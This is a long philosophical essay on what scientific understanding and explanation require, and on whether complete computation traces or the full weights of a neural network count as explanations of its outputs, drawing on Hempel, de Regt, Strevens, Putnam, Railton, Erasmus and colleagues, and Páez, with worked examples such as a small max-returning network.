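The philosophers of science Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski instead hold that understanding something means being able to answer what-if questions about it correctly. Woodward had already required explanations to help with such questions. By Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's standard, the sailors who predicted the tides before Newton did not understand them, because they could not have worked out what would happen if the moon were half as far away. With Newton's theory, we can work out that the moon's tide-raising force would be eight times as strong.

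This test allows for degrees. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, Ylikoski measures a person's understanding roughly by how wide a range of circumstances their predictions cover and how precise those predictions are. Someone may know what heating the vessel does to the pressure but not what would happen if we replaced the gas with the same number of heavier molecules at the same temperature. The pressure would stay the same, because the heavier molecules move just slowly enough to keep mv² unchanged. But Ylikoski does not equate understanding with prediction. People can handle an object and predict its behaviour without being able to put their knowledge into words, but science also requires them to explain what they know to others.

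The oracle is a problem for a careless version of the what-if account, because anyone who can consult it can answer what-if questions about any experiment and so would seem to understand everything. Requiring people to answer without help would rule out too much, since a physicist who needs a pencil and a diagram would not understand much either. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski rightly count diagrams and models as legitimate aids. A better response is that the physicist can follow how a change in the question leads to a change in the answer, while someone consulting the oracle sees only the two answers.

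### Knowing an explanation and grasping it

Michael Strevens and Kareem Khalifa seem to take a simpler view. For Strevens, a person understands a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. Khalifa holds that understanding is knowledge of an explanation. On his account, as Hubert and Malfatti describe it in *Towards Ideal Understanding* (2023), someone minimally understands why a thing happened if they believe that a certain explanation is correct, and it is at least approximately correct. They understand better if they grasp more of the correct explanations and the links between them, or if their grasp comes closer to scientific knowledge, which people gain by comparing an explanation with its rivals.

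The links matter because a person can know two explanations without realising that they are related. Hubert and Malfatti use the example of a falling cannonball. We can explain its fall by Newton's law of gravitation or by the conversion of potential energy into kinetic energy, and someone who knows both explanations would understand the fall better if they also knew that the two are related.

On this view, a theory of explanation settles which explanations are correct, and the receiver only has to take one in. But Newman shows that "taking in" an explanation can mean very different things. A physics novice can memorise the law of refraction, the path of sunlight through spherical raindrops and the conclusion that a rainbow appears. The novice may have excellent reasons to believe all of it, and may even know *that* the conclusion follows, without seeing why it does. Newman compares this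 to memorising a single game of chess and claiming to understand how to win against grandmasters.

So Strevens and Khalifa need "grasp" to mean more than true, well-founded belief. With enough patience, an employee could check the forty thousand pages of the loan explanation one at a time and come to know that every premise is true and every step valid. The employee then understands the rejection if grasping requires only that knowledge, but may be no better off than the novice with the rainbow if it requires seeing how the premises together lead to "reject".

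The obvious way to fill the gap is to require abilities. Khalifa later conceded, in an exchange with de Regt quoted by Kitajima, that "explanatory knowledge requires explanatory abilities". Höhl (2024), in *Scientific Understanding*, goes further and argues that understanding is itself an ability, which people show by grasping how a phenomenon's relations fit together and by articulating new explanations. On her account, understanding is impossible without explanation but is not a type of propositional knowledge. Höhl uses her own hair as an example. She can know that it is blond by looking at it, but to understand why, she has to connect this fact with others, such as her parents' hair colour and the way genes pass it on.

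Accounts that base understanding on abilities also have a gap. De Regt's criterion for understanding a phenomenon, for example, requires only that a suitable explanation exist. Lawler objects that understanding relates a phenomenon, an explanation and a subject, so somebody has to have the explanation, and de Regt does not say what having it involves.

Newman thinks de Regt also requires the wrong ability. A passenger may follow an explanation of why planes stay up, including the difference in air pressure above and below the wing, and see that the conclusion follows. Newman would say this passenger understands, even if they are very bad at deriving anything. Research on reading supports the distinction between following an explanation and solving new problems with it. The psychologist Walter Kintsch describes comprehension as largely automatic and problem solving as controlled and effortful.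 Newman therefore defines understanding by the causal and logical inferences a person makes while building a mental model of what the explanation describes.

De Regt can answer that he requires only a qualitative sense of what follows, not exact derivations. Newman anticipates this answer and replies that such a sense is too slight to count as *scientific* understanding. But the two positions are closer than Newman suggests. If the passenger has a mental model in which the pressure difference holds the plane up, they should be able to say what would happen if the difference disappeared. If they can't, it is hard to see how they followed the explanation.

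### Is understanding only a feeling?

Like Hempel, Trout distrusts the feeling of understanding, and he gives psychological grounds. People accept an explanation when it "feels right", and Trout traces this feeling partly to two well-documented biases, overconfidence and hindsight. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem foreseeable once we know it, which would explain why, in Zilsel's example of the bombed town, either reaction seems natural once we hear of it.

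Trout claims that a sense of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. The ancient physician Galen blamed melancholy on black bile, and Trout supposes that this diagnosis gave him a gratifying sense of understanding. Alchemists must have had the same experience. Darwin also found his explanation of the origin of species satisfying, and he was right, so the feeling does sometimes accompany the truth. It can also do damage, because people tend to stop looking for an explanation once they feel they understand.

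Supporters of epistemic accounts can accept nearly all of this. According to Kitajima, de Regt also regards the sense of understanding as subjective and unreliable, and separates it from understanding a theory or a phenomenon. Both of these kinds of understanding consist in abilities that other people can check. A physician who felt sure about black bile would still have drawn wrong conclusions from the theory about which treatments would cure a melancholy patient.

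De Regt also argues, in *The epistemic value of understanding* (2009), that science cannot achieve its epistemic aims without the pragmatic side of explanation that Hempel set apart. Newman reports De Regt's example of an aeroplane, in which knowing the conditions around the wing and Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a flow to its pressure, is not enough to explain why the plane stays up. Someone also needs the skill to construct the argument, which involves choosing the relevant law and deciding what to leave out of their picture of the wing. Logic doesn't determine these choices. This is a strong point against Hempel's division, but it shows only that whoever *produces* an explanation needs skill. The example of the novice with the rainbow provides the further argument needed to show that the receiver does too.

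Trout later objected, in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*, that de Regt had fundamentally misread his proposal. Trout does believe in genuine understanding, and Newman lists his conditions for it: the belief is at least approximately true, the person has enough relevant background knowledge, and a reliable process produced the belief. But the rainbow novice could meet all three. Trout therefore has a good case against trusting the feeling of understanding, but not against requiring abilities. He and de Regt do disagree about truth, since de Regt holds in *Scientific understanding* (2015) that the crucial condition for understanding is intelligibility.

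### Newton's gravity and the charge of relativism

If intelligibility depends on people's skills, a theory can be intelligible to one community and not to another. Critics worry that understanding then becomes a matter of fashion. The standard test case is the reception of Newton's theory of gravitation.

Newton's *Principia* (1687) explained the tides, the orbits of the planets and the fall of a stone by an attraction between all matter. Many natural philosophers of the time believed that bodies could act on each other only by contact. Gottfried Leibniz and Christiaan Huygens rejected attraction across empty space, and Newton himself wrote in 1693 that such attraction, with nothing to carry the force, was "so great an absurdity" that no competent thinker could accept it. A century later, physicists routinely used attraction at a distance and modelled other forces on it, though the law of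 gravitation had not changed. Did the theory fail to make the tides understandable in 1690 and succeed in 1790?

De Regt accepts that intelligibility can change in this way but denies that this makes it arbitrary. Intelligibility depends on how a theory's features match a scientific community's skills, and it is a matter of fact whether its members can use the theory to construct explanations. Similarly, whether a page of Greek is legible depends on who is looking at it, but a reader cannot make it legible by deciding that it is. De Regt's other conditions, agreement with the evidence and consistency, also apply in every context, though he allows scientists to weigh them differently.

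De Regt also distinguishes two kinds of intelligibility, as Hubert and Malfatti explain. A theory is scientifically intelligible to people if they can use its tools to explain and predict, and metaphysically intelligible if it fits a picture of the world that makes sense to them. De Regt links the two because such a picture often supplies the concepts that scientists reason with. Someone who thinks of all forces as pushes may find it hard to work with a pull across empty space.

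Huygens is an awkward case for this connection. He called Newton's principle of attraction absurd, but he accepted that the force on the planets weakens with the square of their distance from the sun, and he could work out where his own theory and Newton's disagreed. Both implied that the spinning earth is slightly flattened at the poles, by about 1 part in 230 on Newton's theory and about 1 part in 578 on Huygens's. His ability to compare the theories in this way shows that he understood Newton's well, even though he disbelieved part of it.

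Hubert and Malfatti would therefore separate metaphysical commitments from intelligibility altogether. They observe that someone can become an expert in astrology while thinking it is fantasy, and that an atheist such as Richard Dawkins can follow a creationist's reasoning. If they are right, the intelligibility of Newton's gravity varied less between physicists of different periods than it first seems, because much of what changed between 1690 and 1790 was what physicists were willing to believe, and only some of it was what they could do.

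Khalifa's review of de Regt's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a more serious difficulty. A just-so story, made up to fit the facts, can be consistent, agree with the evidence and be easy to reason with. It would then seem to meet all of de Regt's conditions, but it is hard to see why it would give anyone understanding. De Regt also accepts that in some contexts the length of a shadow explains the height of a flagpole. Khalifa thinks he didn't need to accept this, because he could have used a separate theory of explanation to determine what explains the height, and intelligibility only to determine whether someone understands it. On that approach, a surveyor who can work out heights from shadows in her head would have an impressive skill but would not know why the pole is 15 metres tall.

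## Can a complete list of state changes explain what a system did?

A trace is the complete step-by-step record of the states a computation passes through on one input. A computer can record one for any run of a neural network. If correct deduction were enough for explanation, it would be hard to give a better explanation of a run than its trace.

### A network with three hidden neurons

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, three hidden neurons and one output, y:

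- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂)
- h₃ = max(0, −x₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

Here "max(0, …)" means that negative sums become 0, as before. These are the network's traces for two pairs of inputs:

| Step | Inputs 3 and 7 | Inputs 9 and −2 |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | max(0, −4) = 0 | max(0, 11) = 11 |
| h₂ | max(0, 7) = 7 | max(0, −2) = 0 |
| h₃ | max(0, −7) = 0 | max(0, 2) = 2 |
| y | 0 + 7 − 0 = 7 | 11 + 0 − 2 = 9 |

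Someone who looks at the outputs 7 and 9 might guess that the network returns the larger input, but a network that returns whichever input is further from zero would also produce them. For the inputs 2 and −9, the first rule gives 2 and the second gives −9, and this network returns 2.

A little algebra settles the matter. If x₂ is zero or more, then h₂ is x₂ and h₃ is 0. If x₂ is negative, then h₂ is 0 and h₃ is −x₂. In both cases h₂ − h₃ = x₂, so we can rewrite the output as:

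y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂

When x₁ is larger than x₂, the output is (x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is x₁. Otherwise it is 0 + x₂, which is x₂. So the network always returns the larger input. The algebra also explains why the network uses two neurons to pass on x₂. A hidden neuron here cannot output a negative number, so one neuron carries x₂ when it is positive and the other when it is negative.

Anyone who knows that the network returns the larger input can answer what-if questions about it. If the first input had been 5 instead of 3, the output would still have been 7, but a first input of 8 would have changed the output to 8. Someone who had only the output and the activations for 3 and 7 would need a new trace to answer each question. With the four formulas, they could work out the rule as we just did, but the trace does not contain that derivation.

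### The trace as a proof

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the trace of a network f on an input x is a formal proof that f(x) = y. Each line of the trace follows by arithmetic from the network's formulas and the lines above it, and the last line is the conclusion. They call this the "straightforward explanation" of the output. It is always available, but they think it is seldom a good one because it is typically neither concise nor illuminating.

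For a large network, a complete list of state changes is far from concise. Suppose a language model has 100 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights, and is dense, meaning it uses every parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so the model performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Someone who checked one operation per second without a break would need about 6,300 years for a single token and more than three million years for a 500-token answer. At fifty operations a page, the list for one token would fill four billion pages, 100,000 times as many as the consultant's explanation of the rejected loan.

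A complete list of state changes can fail to explain what a system did even when the list is short. Each trace in the table has only four lines, which most people can check in under a minute, and the pattern is already missing. A million such traces would make the guess about the larger input safer, but they still wouldn't include the pattern or the reason it holds.

### Pegs, Martians and chromosomes

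The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument in the 1970s about a peg and a board. The board has a round hole 1 inch across and a square hole with 1-inch sides. A rigid cubical peg with 15/16-inch sides goes through the square hole but not the round one. The explanation is that the peg's sides are shorter than the square hole's, but the diagonal of its face is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, too wide for the round hole.

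In principle, we could also deduce the result from a description of every particle in the peg and the board. Putnam denied that this deduction would explain the result, because an explanation has to bring out the relevant features and not bury them in irrelevant detail. Lugg replies in *Putnam on reductionism* that someone who thinks deduction is enough can reject this requirement and say that the deduction explains the result but is not a *revealing* explanation.

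The two deductions differ in what they cover, so the dispute is not only about a word. The deduction from particles applies to a single peg in a single arrangement, while the one from geometry applies to any rigid peg of that size, whether wood or steel.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, develops Robert Nozick's example of Martians whose physics is so good that they can predict everything people do from the motions of particles. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But the broker could have placed the order with countless other movements and words, and the market would have responded in the same way. Dennett thinks that Martians who did not see this would be missing something "perfectly objective". He compares them to someone who doesn't realise that many different devices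 could serve as the spark plug in an engine.

He then imagines a contest between a Martian and a human. They overhear a Mrs Gardner on the telephone, telling someone to pick up a bottle of wine on the way home and asking whether he is bringing his boss to dinner. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside with two people and a bottle in it. This success looks like magic to the Martian, who makes the same prediction only after calculating the car's whole journey, including when it brakes to avoid a collision.

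Dennett uses the story to argue that beliefs and desires are real patterns in behaviour. Whether or not he is right, the Martian's perfect prediction doesn't show which changes to the physical events would have left the outcome the same. Dennett points out a flaw in the story: a Martian who bets against a human is already treating that human as someone with beliefs. He replies that the Martians might fail to apply the concepts of belief and desire to people, but must have these concepts if they apply them to themselves.

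Philip Kitcher argued in 1984 that classical genetics does not reduce to molecular biology. Genes on different chromosomes are usually inherited independently. The textbook explanation is that chromosomes pair up before a sperm or egg cell forms, and one from each pair goes into the new cell, independently of the other pairs. So if a parent has two versions of each of two such genes, a sperm or egg cell has a ½ × ½ = ¼ chance of getting any particular combination. Kitcher thought that a molecular description of how the chromosomes move would not improve this explanation, because any process that paired and separated things in this way would give the same result. C. Kenneth Waters later challenged the details of his argument.

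### Keeping only what made a difference

The examples suggest that a good explanation leaves out whatever made no difference to the outcome, but they don't show how to identify it. Michael Strevens proposes starting with a true causal model that entails the event, then making the model as abstract as possible while it still entails the event. According to the review of his book *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the result should strike the best balance of generality, accuracy and cohesion. The cohesion requirement prevents us from gaining generality just by joining unrelated causes with an "or". Strevens calls the resulting model an explanatory kernel, and it contains only difference-makers.

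When the network's inputs are 3 and 7, the trace begins with "x₁ is 3". We can weaken this to "x₁ is at most 7", and the output of 7 still follows. We cannot drop it, because if x₁ were 12 the output would be 12. We also have to keep the exact value of x₂. The explanation is then that the second input was 7 and the first was no larger.

The trace for 9 and −2 is more misleading, because a reader could easily conclude from it that the second input had a large influence on the result. The −2 raises two of the three hidden neurons, h₁ to 11 and h₃ to 2, but these effects cancel in the output. If we change the −2 to −5, h₁ becomes 14 and h₃ becomes 5, and the output is still 9. All that mattered about the second input was that it was no larger than 9. Every line of the trace is true and part of the calculation, but none of them shows that the exact value −2 is irrelevant.

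Physical systems also have influences of this kind. Molecules in a gas collide constantly, and each collision changes the paths of the molecules involved. A complete record of the gas would include every collision, but Strevens argues in *Depth* that collisions make no difference to whether the gas conforms to Boyle's law.

### Marr's three levels

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for studying any machine that processes information. The *computational* level is what the machine computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The *algorithmic* level is the procedure it uses and how it represents its inputs and outputs. The *implementation* level is how physical parts carry out the procedure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply these levels to neural networks.

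Suppose our small network is part of a fire alarm with two temperature sensors. At the computational level, it returns the higher of the two readings, which is appropriate because a fire near either sensor should set off the alarm. At the algorithmic level, it subtracts the second reading from the first, replaces the result with 0 if it is negative, and adds the second reading. At the implementation level, a chip multiplies and adds stored numbers.

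Another network could return the same output by a different algorithm. It could add the two readings, add the distance between them, and halve the total. For 3 and 7, this gives (3 + 7 + 4) / 2 = 7. The two networks would be the same at the computational level, but their traces would have little in common. Conversely, the same algorithm can run on a phone or on paper. *Can Psychological Software Be Reduced to Physiological Hardware* makes the general point that physically very different computers can compute the same function, even with different programs, and that we are hardly ever interested in comparing them transistor by transistor.

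Ayonrinde and Jaburi class the trace as an explanation at the implementation level. In the small network, it is also close to an explanation at the algorithmic level, because each hidden neuron computes a quantity we can name. For example, h₁ is the amount by which the first input exceeds the second. Once we label the neurons, we can follow the algorithm through the trace. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that the important variables in large networks are generally not single neurons or weights, so researchers have to discover these variables before they can label them.

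### The ideal explanatory text

Peter Railton gives perhaps the best argument for valuing complete records in *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981). He starts from the fact that scientists accept many explanations that are much shorter than a full deduction. If we ask why a Geiger counter is clicking, "the rock next to it contains uranium" is a good answer, although it mentions no law. Railton proposes that the answer is good because it gives us information about a much longer "ideal explanatory text". This text would contain the whole story of why the counter clicked, including radioactive decay, the workings of Geiger counters and how the uranium got into the rock. An answer explains more when it removes more uncertainty about what the ideal text contains.

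Nobody could write such a text, and if time is infinitely divisible, it would be infinitely long. Railton replies that scientists aim to be able to produce any part of it when they need to, not to write it all out. A geologist can supply one part and a physicist another.

This also helps with van Fraassen's problem with relevance. The context of a question determines which part of the text the questioner wants, but not what the text contains. Someone who asks for an astrological explanation of Kennedy's death gets none, because the positions of the planets at his birth are not in the text. Lloyd and Anderson report in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (1993) that Salmon recommended Railton's idea for this purpose.

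A trace is at most part of Railton's ideal text for a network's output. Railton says the ideal text extends to "all levels of analysis" and includes derivations of the laws involved. For the small network, it would presumably include the fact that the output is the larger input. Railton also thinks statistical reasoning adds explanatory information about a gas, even when its molecules follow deterministic laws, because it shows that the gas will spend most of its time near equilibrium from a very wide range of starting positions. A list of the positions one gas actually went through would not show this.

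On Railton's account, then, engineers can produce any line of a large network's trace and still be unable to fill in most of the ideal text. One weakness of the account, which Railton admits, is that he has no satisfactory measure of explanatory information and has to count the statement "the ideal text contains more than a hundred words" as a very slight explanation of anything.

### Sober's defence of detail

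In *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (1999), Elliott Sober argues that Putnam was wrong to dismiss the particles, because explaining too much is different from not explaining at all. It would be a mistake to say that the peg goes through the square hole because it is green, since its colour is causally irrelevant. A description of the particles may bore us, but the particles make the peg rigid and give it its size.

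A defender of Putnam could reply that the particles fail the same test as the colour. The peg would still have gone through only the square hole if it had been red, or if it had consisted of different particles with the same overall shape. Sober answers that a fair comparison would also have to keep the particles as they are and change the shape. That is impossible, because the particles and their arrangement determine the shape. So this test can't show that the shape is causally responsible and the particles aren't.

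Sober also describes a case in which detail clearly helps. Suppose half of all cigarettes contain one ingredient that causes lung cancer, and the other half contain a different one. To use invented figures, smokers have a 30% chance of cancer with the first ingredient and a 10% chance with the second. The general explanation, "she smoked", gives a probability of 20%, the average of the two. Someone who knows which ingredient she inhaled can give the right probability for her, and perhaps explain why she has one type of tumour and not another, which might matter for her treatment.

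Putnam thought that more general explanations are objectively better. Sober thought that science aims at depth as well as breadth, and that the choice between them is a matter of taste. Lauren Ross has since argued that Sober misses important aspects of cases where many different arrangements produce the same higher-level property, and that these cases do create problems for explaining biology from the bottom up.

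Sober is right that a low-level explanation can be a real explanation, and sometimes the better one, but this is not enough to defend the trace. In the smoking example, researchers found the one ingredient that mattered rather than listing every molecule in the smoke, and someone with only a trace has yet to do this. Sober's reply about the particles also doesn't apply to the −2 in the second trace, because we can change −2 to −5 while leaving the first input alone. The output stays the same, so in this respect the exact value of the second input is like the peg's colour.

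### Finding where a calculation went wrong

A trace is most useful for finding which step of a calculation failed. Angius and Tamburrini (2017), in *Explaining Engineered Computing Systems' Behaviour*, discuss a program that computes factorials, such as 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 for the number 3. The program starts with a counter at 0 and a result of 1. As long as the counter is *less than* the number entered, the program adds 1 to the counter and multiplies the result by the counter's new value. Suppose the programmer types "less than or equal to" by mistake. If we enter 3, the result starts at 1 and becomes 1, 2, 6 and then 24. The trace shows that the loop ran four times instead of three, which leads us to the faulty line.

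Even here, we need to know more than the trace. Suppose the programmer gets the mathematical definition wrong, thinking the factorial of 0 is 2, and sets the initial result to 2. The program then returns 12 for an input of 3, and every step does what the programmer intended. Angius and Tamburrini argue that the details of the code and the circuits then help explain why the computer did this calculation, but not why it was *incorrect*. If the fault is in a circuit, however, the explanation has to mention physical parts.

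We could also use a trace to find a hardware fault in our small network. If h₃ were stuck at 0, the network would still return 7 for the inputs 3 and 7, but it would return 11 for 9 and −2. We could compare the trace with the formulas and see that h₃ should have been 2.

This method is much less helpful when a trained network makes a mistake, such as rejecting a loan application it should have accepted. Usually every multiplication in the trace is correct and only the final answer is wrong. Engineers can use the trace to rule out a broken chip, but they can't look for the step that departs from the plan, because nobody planned what each hidden neuron should output.

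### How the three accounts judge a trace

On the deductive-nomological (DN) account, the trace does not yet explain any event. It is a mathematical truth that the network's function gives 7 for the inputs 3 and 7, so the proof needs no law of nature. To explain why a screen displayed "7", we can add premises about what someone typed, how the chip is built and which physical laws govern its circuits. The resulting argument meets all of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions.

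A much shorter argument also meets the DN account's four conditions: this machine displays the larger of two numbers, someone typed 3 and 7, and therefore it displayed 7. The general premise is about one machine, but that premise follows from the physical laws and the design of the chip, much as Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. The conditions give no reason to prefer this argument to the longer one.

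On an ontic account, the voltages in the chip explain the display, whether or not anyone records them. Salmon explains events by tracing causal processes, so for him a sufficiently detailed physical trace would come close to a complete description of what explains the output. Strevens also looks for explanations in real causes, but he would remove from the trace whatever made no difference to the output. One can therefore think a trace is a poor explanation without referring to its readers. Part of Putnam's complaint is of this kind, since an irrelevant detail is irrelevant however patient the reader is.

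On epistemic accounts, whether a trace explains a system also depends on the person who receives it. An employee of the alarm company might check the traces for 3 and 7 and for 9 and −2 and find no errors. If the employee still can't say what the network returns for 8 and 7 without running it, then on an epistemic account the traces have not explained the network to them. A colleague who is good at algebra might find the rule in a few minutes from the formulas at the side of the same table.

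## Are neural networks already explained by their weights?

Many researchers believe that a neural network becomes harder to explain as it becomes more accurate, because difficult tasks usually take a large and complicated network. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, point out that this belief has a strange consequence in medicine, because if doctors can judge only systems that someone can explain, then the more often a system is right, the less able they are to judge whether to trust it. They reply that complexity doesn't make anything less explainable. On their view, we already have explanations of neural networks but don't understand those explanations.

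### The indefeasibility thesis

They call their claim the indefeasibility thesis: however complex an explanation becomes, what it explains remains just as explainable as before. For the deductive-nomological (DN) account, the argument is short. Suppose an explanandum E follows from a law L and some particular conditions C. Now replace L with more detailed laws, L₁ to Lₙ, that together entail L. We can first deduce L from these and then carry on as before, so E still follows:

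If L₁, …, Lₙ entail L, and L and C entail E, then L₁, …, Lₙ and C entail E.

For example, a steel ball on a table starts to roll because someone brought a magnet close and magnets attract iron and steel. A physicist could replace that law with laws about the force on each bit of the metal, the friction of the table and the motion of bodies. The new explanation is longer and harder to follow, but it is still a valid deduction from true laws. The argument works for any n, so a DN explanation can be arbitrarily long.

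Erasmus and colleagues argue similarly for Hempel's account of statistical explanation, which explains an event by showing that it was probable, and for Salmon's account of causal processes. They extend the argument to more recent accounts that explain a phenomenon by describing a mechanism, meaning the parts and activities that together produce it. Discovering more parts makes the description longer, but "complex mechanisms are mechanisms no less".

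Erasmus and colleagues admit that many bad explanations meet their standard. Suppose someone explains why a sample of salt dissolved and adds an irrelevant premise about salt under a spell. Erasmus and colleagues think this makes the explanation worse, but that it is still an explanation because the conclusion follows from the other premises. The thesis therefore shows that length is not a further problem for the DN account, but it does not solve the account's existing problem with irrelevant facts.

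### Eleven million premises about a mammogram

Their main example is a network from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Massachusetts General Hospital that sorts mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. The developers trained it on 41,479 images. In use at the hospital, the network agreed with expert radiologists 90% of the time on which of four categories an image belonged to. It has 18 layers and about 11 million weights.

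Suppose a neural network classes a mammogram as "dense". The explanans that Erasmus and colleagues propose lists every weight, the connections between the neurons, the value of each pixel in the image, and the rule that the network returns the most probable category. "Dense" follows from these premises by arithmetic. (They also list the output value as a premise, which would make the argument circular, but they don't need it because the other premises already entail it.) The full deduction is the trace of the network on that image.

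They accept that a radiologist would learn almost nothing from this, but they don't think this means the radiologist has no explanation. Most philosophers of understanding hold that understanding a phenomenon requires having an explanation of it. It doesn't follow that everyone who has an explanation understands the phenomenon, just as people need a book in order to read it but can have books they haven't read.

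This is correct as logic, but it doesn't refute epistemic accounts, because their proponents don't make that inference. They think a text counts as an explanation only if it enables its receiver to understand. Erasmus and colleagues' main argument against this view is that it is useful to keep the two words separate, because we can then see that complexity harms understanding but not explanation.

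### Turning one explanation into another

If nobody understands an explanation, we need a way to improve it. Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" to mean producing a more understandable explanation from an existing one. They classify interpretations by three pairs of terms.

An interpretation is *partial* if it leaves the explanandum unchanged. In the fire-alarm network, which returns the higher of two readings, we could replace the trace for 3 and 7 with "the second reading was 7 and the first was no higher". Both explain why the output was 7. A *total* interpretation changes the explanandum too. Suppose an explanation concludes that a variable v affects how the network classifies breast tissue, and we learn that v stands for tissue that looks white on the scan. Replacing v throughout gives a new explanation, which concludes that white tissue affects the classification.

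An explanation is *local* relative to a more *global* one if it explains only some of what the other explains. Suppose a network has learned to return the absolute value of a number, so that both 5 and −5 give 5. If we only want to explain its outputs for positive numbers, we can use the simpler rule that it returns its input, although this rule fails for negative numbers such as −5.

An *approximative* interpretation replaces the network with something simpler that gives similar outputs, such as a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions. A big enough tree can match the network's outputs as closely as we like, but in practice such trees become very large. If we prune the tree to make it readable, its outputs match the network's less closely. An *isomorphic* interpretation keeps the network's structure and changes only the presentation, much as rewriting XLVII × XIX as 47 ×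 19 makes the problem easier for most people to work with.

Many popular methods combine these types. For example, a picture highlighting the pixels that most affected one classification is usually both local and approximative.

This classification is useful, but it doesn't show whether a good interpretation exists in a given case. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) cites proofs by Bassan and colleagues and by Adolfi and colleagues that, for most non-trivial models, it is computationally intractable to generate explanations that are both interpretable and faithful to the model's outputs. The time needed can grow so fast with the size of the model that no computer would finish. The indefeasibility thesis therefore guarantees that a long explanation always exists, but not that anyone can find a short one. An approximation is strictly false of the network, so it isn't clear that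 it meets Hempel's requirement of truth.

### Do the weights unify anything?

Yunus Prasetya objected in 2022 that the indefeasibility thesis is false on Kitcher's account, which says that science explains by deriving many conclusions from few argument patterns. Erasmus and Brunet grant part of this objection in *Interpretability and Unification* (2022). A full description of a network adds a huge number of premises. Sometimes these help us derive only that network's outputs, and then the description makes our stock of arguments less unified.

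They reply that a derivation that belongs to a less unified set is still an explanation, though it may advance our understanding less. But Kitcher ruled out deriving a flagpole's height from its shadow because that derivation belongs to a less unified set than its rivals do. If a little unification is enough, then the shadow's length explains the flagpole's height, and Kitcher's account loses its main advantage over Hempel's.

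Erasmus and Brunet also point to unity in research on networks. Engineers train very different systems with the same error-reducing procedure, called gradient descent. The design behind the mammogram classifier can also sort photographs into more than 1,000 categories. These facts help to explain why training works, or why one design suits many tasks, but they don't explain why the classifier labelled this woman's mammogram "dense".

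A better reply to Prasetya's objection is that every neuron does the same kind of arithmetic. We can treat this arithmetic as a single argument pattern and the weights as values to fill in, much as an astronomer fills in the masses and positions of planets in Newton's laws. A network's trace is then highly unified, because it uses a few patterns billions of times. This would save the indefeasibility thesis from the objection, but it wouldn't make the trace any easier to understand.

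### Does a model explain less as it gets bigger?

Ratti and López-Rubio (2018) defended nearly the opposite view in *Mechanistic Models and the Explanatory Limits of Machine Learning*, two years before *What is Interpretability?* appeared. They hold that a model of a mechanism can't explain anything unless it is intelligible to the people who work with it, and that it becomes less intelligible as its components multiply. Their argument concerns models that machine learning produces in molecular biology, but if it is sound, it should also apply to explanations of a network's own outputs.

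One of Ratti and López-Rubio's examples is how some bacteria defend themselves against viruses. One enzyme cuts DNA wherever a certain sequence occurs. A second enzyme chemically marks that sequence in the bacterium's own DNA, which protects that DNA from the first enzyme. A biologist who knows this can work out that blocking the second enzyme will make the bacterium destroy its own DNA. Ratti and López-Rubio hold that being able to plan such interventions makes a model intelligible.

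Nobody can follow the effects of a change through a whole model with hundreds of components. Ratti and López-Rubio cite experiments by the psychologist Mary Hegarty, who found that people looking at a diagram of a machine work out its motion one part at a time, and lose track of earlier parts as they reach later ones. But adding components tends to improve a machine-learning model's predictions. Their example is PARADIGM, a program that uses a patient's genetic data to infer which groups of interacting molecules a tumour has disrupted. It predicts better when it includes more genes and molecules, but the result is harder to turn into an account of how the tumour behaves.

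López-Rubio and Ratti, in *Data Science and Molecular Biology*, describe this as a trade-off between prediction and mechanistic explanation. *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* quotes their strongest claim, that biologists who want the best performance "cannot even in principle elaborate fully-fledged mechanistic explanations".

"In principle" is too strong. A car has thousands of parts, but a mechanic can reason about the engine, the gearbox and the brakes. Hegarty's experiments show that people can follow only a few parts at once, which is a good reason to look for a description with fewer, larger parts but can't show that none exists. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, agrees that growing complexity challenges explanations that only break a network into parts, and proposes topological explanations, which appeal to the overall pattern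 of connections.

### Páez's case against the DN explanation

In *Axe the X in XAI* ("XAI" is short for "explainable AI"), Páez (2024) argues that the claim that networks are explainable is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an explanation is just whatever causes the output, known or unknown. According to Páez, it is false if an explanation is a true text about those causes, because we can't always give one. Erasmus and colleagues take an explanation to be a text. They reject the first, purely ontic reading because people who call for explainable AI aren't asking for causes that exist whether or not anyone describes them.

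Páez quotes Hempel's view that a sentence equivalent to a finite list of particular facts is not a law. A description of a trained network seems to be such a list (one weight is 0.0173, the next is −2.4, and so on), so on Hempel's view it would not be a law.

A better candidate for the law is the rule that the weights define, which assigns a category to every possible image. This rule seems general enough for Hempel. Although we could in theory write it as a table with one row for each of the finitely many possible images of a given size, each row would still be general, because it would apply every time anyone ran the network on that image. We can also use the rule to work out what the network would have returned for an image that nobody has ever shown it. By contrast, if all the apples in a basket are red, we can't infer that a green apple would have been red if we had put it there.

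As with the fire alarm's trace, the rule is true by arithmetic if it describes a mathematical function, so no experiment could test it. If it describes the hospital's computer, it can be a derived law, like Kepler's, that follows from the physics of circuits together with facts about this computer, including the weights. So Páez is right that weights aren't laws, but the DN explanation still works if we treat them as particular conditions.

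Páez also argues that we have no direct access to the hidden layers, so we can't verify which weights produced an output or know that our explanation is true. He relies on the fact that different sets of weights can produce the same outputs. In the fire-alarm network, for example, swapping the neurons h₁ and h₂, along with all their weights, would change no output, so someone who sees only inputs and outputs couldn't tell the two versions apart.

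But anyone who has the model file can read every weight exactly, without inferring it from the model's outputs. The objection does apply to a clinic that sends its images to a company's server and gets back only a category.

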